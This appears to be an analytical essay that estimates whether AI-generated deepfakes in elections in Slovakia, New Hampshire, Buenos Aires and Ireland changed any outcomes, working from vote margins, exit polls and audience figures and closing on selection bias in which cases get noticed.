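PS, Šimečka's party, finished 0.7 points below its average in the three polls, which is well within their margin of error. The bigger surprise was Fico's party, Smer, which finished 3.6 points above its average. If the recording had driven many voters away from Šimečka, PS should have fallen further below its polling average.

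Some of that rise may have come from Republika supporters who switched to Smer late in the campaign because they wanted the strongest party on their side to win. Republika finished about three points below its average. Polls also tend to miss some Smer voters. *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurate* (Dohnal, 2023) reports that every agency underestimated the party, apparently because some of its anti-system voters refuse to talk to pollsters.

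#### What went wrong with the exit poll

*Beyond the deepfake hype* uses the same explanation for the exit polls, but that explanation can't account for the size of the error. Focus's exit poll, as reported by The Slovak Spectator, was only one point too low for Smer but 5.5 points too high for PS. If Smer voters had refused more often than everyone else, by just enough to reduce their party from 22.9% to 21.9%, the other parties would have risen slightly in proportion, and PS would have been at 18.2%, not 23.5%. PS voters must have been overrepresented for some other reason as well.

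The choice of polling stations is one possibility. Gyárfášová, Hlatky and Slosiarik (2024) explain in *Mobile Voters* that Focus interviewed 19,945 voters in 170 of about 6,000 districts, which it picked because they had matched the national result in earlier elections. More than half of voters did not repeat their previous choice in 2023, so those districts may no longer have been typical.

The recording could have added to the exit poll's error without changing any votes, if a story about vote-rigging made suspicious voters less willing to talk to pollsters.

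#### How many votes it would have taken

Smer beat PS by five points, or almost 150,000 votes. To have changed the winner, the recording would have had to move about 75,000 voters from PS to Smer, or keep about 150,000 PS voters at home.

About one voter in five supported PS. If the recording's audience was typical, 143,000 listeners would have included fewer than 29,000 PS supporters. Even if the recording had moved all of them to Smer, Smer would have come first without it. An audience of 500,000 would have included about 100,000 PS supporters, and three quarters of them would have had to switch to Smer, the party most opposed to their own, for the recording to change the result. The real audience probably included a smaller share of PS supporters, since Krissak found that the recording spread mainly in Telegram channels that usually support Fico.

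A more realistic estimate is far smaller, with PS losing about 2,000 votes. This assumes 143,000 listeners, the two-point effect from the earlier worked example, 70% of that effect remaining on election day, and no corrections. Nobody tested this recording on Slovak voters, so the true effect could be several times larger or close to zero. The effect would have to be about 40 times this estimate to change which party came first, even if every vote PS lost went to Smer.

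PS's own analysis of the campaign points the same way. Its vice-president, Tomáš Valášek, told The Times that the analysis suggested the party had done better at winning over undecided voters in the last days. This is useful because PS lost and had an obvious reason to blame the fake. But it is weak evidence, since PS might have won even more of those voters without the recording.

Żarna (2024) concludes that the attacks on PS affected the result to an extent that is impossible to determine. That is hard to defend, because data too poor to show the size of an effect usually can't rule out an effect of zero. The Dial's article has a similar problem, because its headline says the fake swung the election while its text says there is no definitive way to gauge the fake's influence.

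### Did it bring out Fico's voters?

The recording could have helped Fico by persuading people who feared a stolen election to vote, even if Šimečka lost no supporters. In *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, Afifi argues that the recording played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls the analysis speculative because of a lack of data. Veronika Hinčová Frankovská, of the fact-checking group Demagog SK, also thought the fakes might have mobilised PS's opponents.

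Ján Hargaš, a colleague of Šimečka's who handled disinformation for PS, told IPI that another fake was driving people to the polls. In it, a cloned Šimečka planned to raise the price of beer. It came out a few days before the vote-rigging recording, so even a clear late surge in turnout would not show which of the two had caused it.

There were certainly voters to mobilise, since turnout rose from 65.8% in 2020 to 68.5% in 2023. Gyárfášová and colleagues found that 25% of people who sat out the 2020 election and returned in 2023 voted for Smer, compared with 12% for PS.

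But those returning voters made up only 8% of Smer's support, or about 54,000 people. Even if all of them voted because of the recording, Smer would still have beaten PS by more than 90,000 votes without it. Most of them presumably had other reasons. Gyárfášová and colleagues report that they were drawn by the party leaders or saw their choice as the lesser evil, and suggest that frustration with a chaotic government brought some back.

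This check relies on the exit poll that badly overestimated PS. It also misses people who voted in 2020 and would have stayed at home in 2023 if they hadn't heard the recording, because an exit poll can't distinguish them from people who always vote.

The recording might equally have kept some of Fico's supporters at home, since people who believe the result is already fixed have less reason to vote. More than half of Slovaks feared manipulation before the recording appeared, according to CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, so it may have had little effect on many listeners either way.

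#### The smaller margins

The parliamentary majority was at stake as well as first place. Fico's party, Smer, governed with Hlas and the Slovak National Party (SNS), and together they had 79 of the 150 seats. SNS won 5.6% of the vote, just over the 5% it needed to enter parliament. With about 18,000 fewer votes, it would have won no seats. If its ten seats had then gone to the other parties in proportion, Smer and Hlas would have had about 74 between them, two short of a majority.

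A fake that brought 18,000 extra SNS voters to the polls could therefore have changed the government, though that was far too few votes to change who came first. It would mean about one extra voter for every eight counted views, which still seems very high. Republika missed the threshold by only about 7,500 votes, so a slightly larger boost to the far right could also have changed parliament by bringing Republika in.

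### New Hampshire's faked Biden calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the New Hampshire calls. CyberScoop reports that he was a paid consultant for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden. Kramer said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

He paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software, and made the calls appear to come from a Democrat who was helping run Biden's campaign in the state. The message told voters to "save your vote for the November election".

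The numbers in this case come from business records but still need careful interpretation. According to the FCC, Kramer asked for a run of "probably 25k", and the calling company had placed 9,581 calls when it stopped at 7:12 on the Sunday evening. Kramer told investigators he had sent the message to 5,000 people. The FCC based its fine on 3,000 calls with a false caller ID, at $1,000 each, then doubled it to $6 million. Estimating the audience from the fine would therefore understate it by two thirds.

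The calls were much better targeted than the Slovak recording. Kramer supplied a list of names and phone numbers in a file whose title referred to voters in New Hampshire's 2020 Democratic primary. The list probably consisted mostly of likely voters, so the calls could have deterred a larger share of recipients from voting than they would have in a random audience.

News organisations were reporting on the calls by Monday morning, and the White House confirmed that day that they were fake. The state attorney general announced an investigation the same day (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024). Recipients had most of a day to learn that the calls were fake before the polls opened, but nobody recorded how many did.

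Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Fortune (2024) reports that Kramer cited this win as evidence that he had not suppressed turnout. The win is almost irrelevant to that question, because Biden finished roughly 55,000 votes ahead of Phillips and would have won even if each of the 9,581 calls had kept a different supporter at home. If one call in ten had done so, almost 1,000 people would not have voted in the primary, with no visible effect on the outcome.

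#### What the courts decided

In *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Ramer (2025) reports that a jury cleared Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the Democratic National Committee had not approved it, and that the message never named Biden. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million.

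Neither the acquittal nor the fine shows whether the calls had an effect. The FCC had to establish that Kramer used a false caller ID and meant to defraud or cause harm, but not that anyone had stayed home.

#### Matching the calls to turnout records

New Hampshire is the only one of the four cases where researchers could measure the effect on turnout directly. Town officials mark off each person who votes, so someone with Kramer's list of recipients could check how many of them voted. No official account of the case reports the result of such a comparison. The list is part of an investigation, and researchers would need permission to use it.

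The unfinished run might have created a good comparison group. If the list had about 25,000 names and the calls stopped after 9,581, some 15,000 similar people were never called. If the company dialled in no particular order, the difference in turnout between the two groups would be a fair estimate of the calls' effect. With those numbers, researchers could reliably detect a drop of about 1.8 percentage points, or roughly 170 voters. If the list had only 5,000 names, there would be no uncalled group, and researchers would have to find similar voters elsewhere.

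### False withdrawals in Buenos Aires and Ireland

On the night before the Buenos Aires city election of 18 May 2025, fake videos spread on X in which former president Mauricio Macri seemed to withdraw his party's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato. He appeared to ask her supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. Macri and Lospennato denied it, and the city's electoral tribunal gave X two hours to remove the posts.

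Adorni came first with about 30% of the vote, Leandro Santoro second with 27% and Lospennato third with 16%. Lospennato would almost certainly have lost without the fake video, but it might have mattered more to the contest between the other two. Adorni beat Santoro by less than three points, or around 45,000 votes. If the video had moved that many people from Lospennato to Adorni, it would have decided who came first. That would have required about one in seven of her would-be voters to see it, believe it and switch to Adorni within a single night and the following day.

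That seems unlikely, but it would require far less than in Slovakia. Researchers would need to know how many of Lospennato's supporters saw the video before they voted. X's viewing logs might have shown this, but a takedown order does not by itself require a platform to keep those logs. A similar fake circulated before Argentina's national election that October.

A few days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a fake bulletin imitating RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn and that the vote would not go ahead. Meta removed it from Facebook after several hours.

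Some reports said the video had about 30,000 views and others said about 30,000 shares, which would imply a much larger audience. Marček's posts in Slovakia had about 15 views for every share, and at that rate 30,000 shares would mean more than 450,000 views. An audience of 30,000 would equal less than 1% of the Irish electorate, and one of 450,000 would equal about 13%, without adjusting for repeat viewers and people abroad.

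Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes, almost 490,000 ahead of her nearest rival. Her win rules out a decisive effect but not a small one. If the video reached 200,000 voters, of whom 60% supported her, and one in 50 of those supporters stayed at home because of it, she would have lost 2,400 votes.

### A lie that has to last only a day

Three of these fakes were meant to change what people did on election day by misleading them about the election itself. The Slovak recording attacked Šimečka's character, though it also portrayed the election as rigged.

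A false claim about voting procedure or a candidate's withdrawal can change votes without changing anyone's opinion of the candidate. Suppose 100,000 voters see a fake withdrawal, 40% of them support the candidate, and only 3% still believe it on election day. Nearly all of the 1,200 supporters who believe it will stay at home or choose someone else. If the same voters instead see a fake scandal and 40% believe it, but only one in 50 of the supporters who believe it abandons the candidate, the candidate loses 320 votes, even though about 13 times as many people believed the scandal.

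A damaged reputation can recover gradually before the vote, but a person who thinks a candidate has withdrawn usually goes on thinking so until something contradicts it. The effect on their vote therefore depends on whether they learn otherwise before voting.

False withdrawals are easier to rebut than invented scandals. The candidate is the best authority on whether they are still running and can settle the matter in one sentence. In Slovakia, by contrast, the AFP fact-checker spent about six hours consulting experts before publishing evidence that a private conversation had never taken place. Correcting a false withdrawal also leaves voters little reason to change their vote, but they may still feel uneasy about a politician after learning that a scandal was invented.

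Voters who go to the polls may also realise that a reported withdrawal is fake when they see the candidate's name on the ballot. That safeguard was weaker in Ireland, where another candidate, Jim Gavin, really had withdrawn earlier in October but stayed on the ballot. His withdrawal had probably made a second one easier to believe. He still received more than 100,000 votes, so even a true and widely reported withdrawal does not remove all of a candidate's support. Anyone who stayed at home because they thought the election had been cancelled would not have seen the ballot.

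When a fake is about election procedure, the speed and reach of the denial matter more than how well it is argued. It also makes sense to ask different survey questions. Asking people whether they like the candidate would miss most of the effect of the Irish video. A pollster would have to ask, before the polls closed, whether voters thought the election was still taking place.

### Anonymous fakes and campaign advertisements in the 2026 midterms

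Videos attributed to Russia circulated in the United States in late October 2026, days before the midterm elections of 3 November. Tracing a video to a foreign operation helps establish who made it and why, but not how many Americans saw it or whether it changed any of their votes.

Campaigns also used AI to make advertisements, which are much easier to study. American broadcasters have to keep public files on the political advertising they sell, including when it ran and what it cost, and campaigns report their spending. Researchers can use those records to compare places where an advertisement ran often with places where it didn't, as they have done for ordinary advertising. The records don't show who was watching, and there may be fewer records of advertisements that appear only online.

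Results for campaign advertisements would not apply easily to an anonymous video, because campaigns repeat their advertisements and put their names on them. Advertisements also leave better records, so most of the evidence about AI-made media could end up being about advertisements.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Journalists notice a fake more readily when its target unexpectedly loses. Suppose 200 fakes have no effect, and half of their targets lose for other reasons. If the press covers 60% of the fakes whose targets lost and 10% of those whose targets won, it will report on 60 losers and 10 winners. Six out of seven publicised targets will have lost, even though the fakes had no effect.

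A fake can make the news even when its target wins, as happened in New Hampshire and Ireland. Both fakes imitated someone famous or a trusted broadcaster, and both had an obvious purpose. A cloned voice that smears a council candidate in a town without a newspaper is much less likely to attract attention, though it may need to change only a few dozen votes to change the result.

Studying more countries helps to some extent. Łabuz and Nehring examined the use of deepfakes in 11 countries in 2023, so their work depends less on a single dramatic election. But such a collection can include only deepfakes that somebody noticed and recognised as fake.

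Selection bias affects the evidence on corrections most. In all four cases, someone denied the fake within about a day of its appearance and before the polls opened. This makes rapid rebuttal look normal, but a fake that fooled a private group on the evening before the vote and then disappeared would probably not be in the record.
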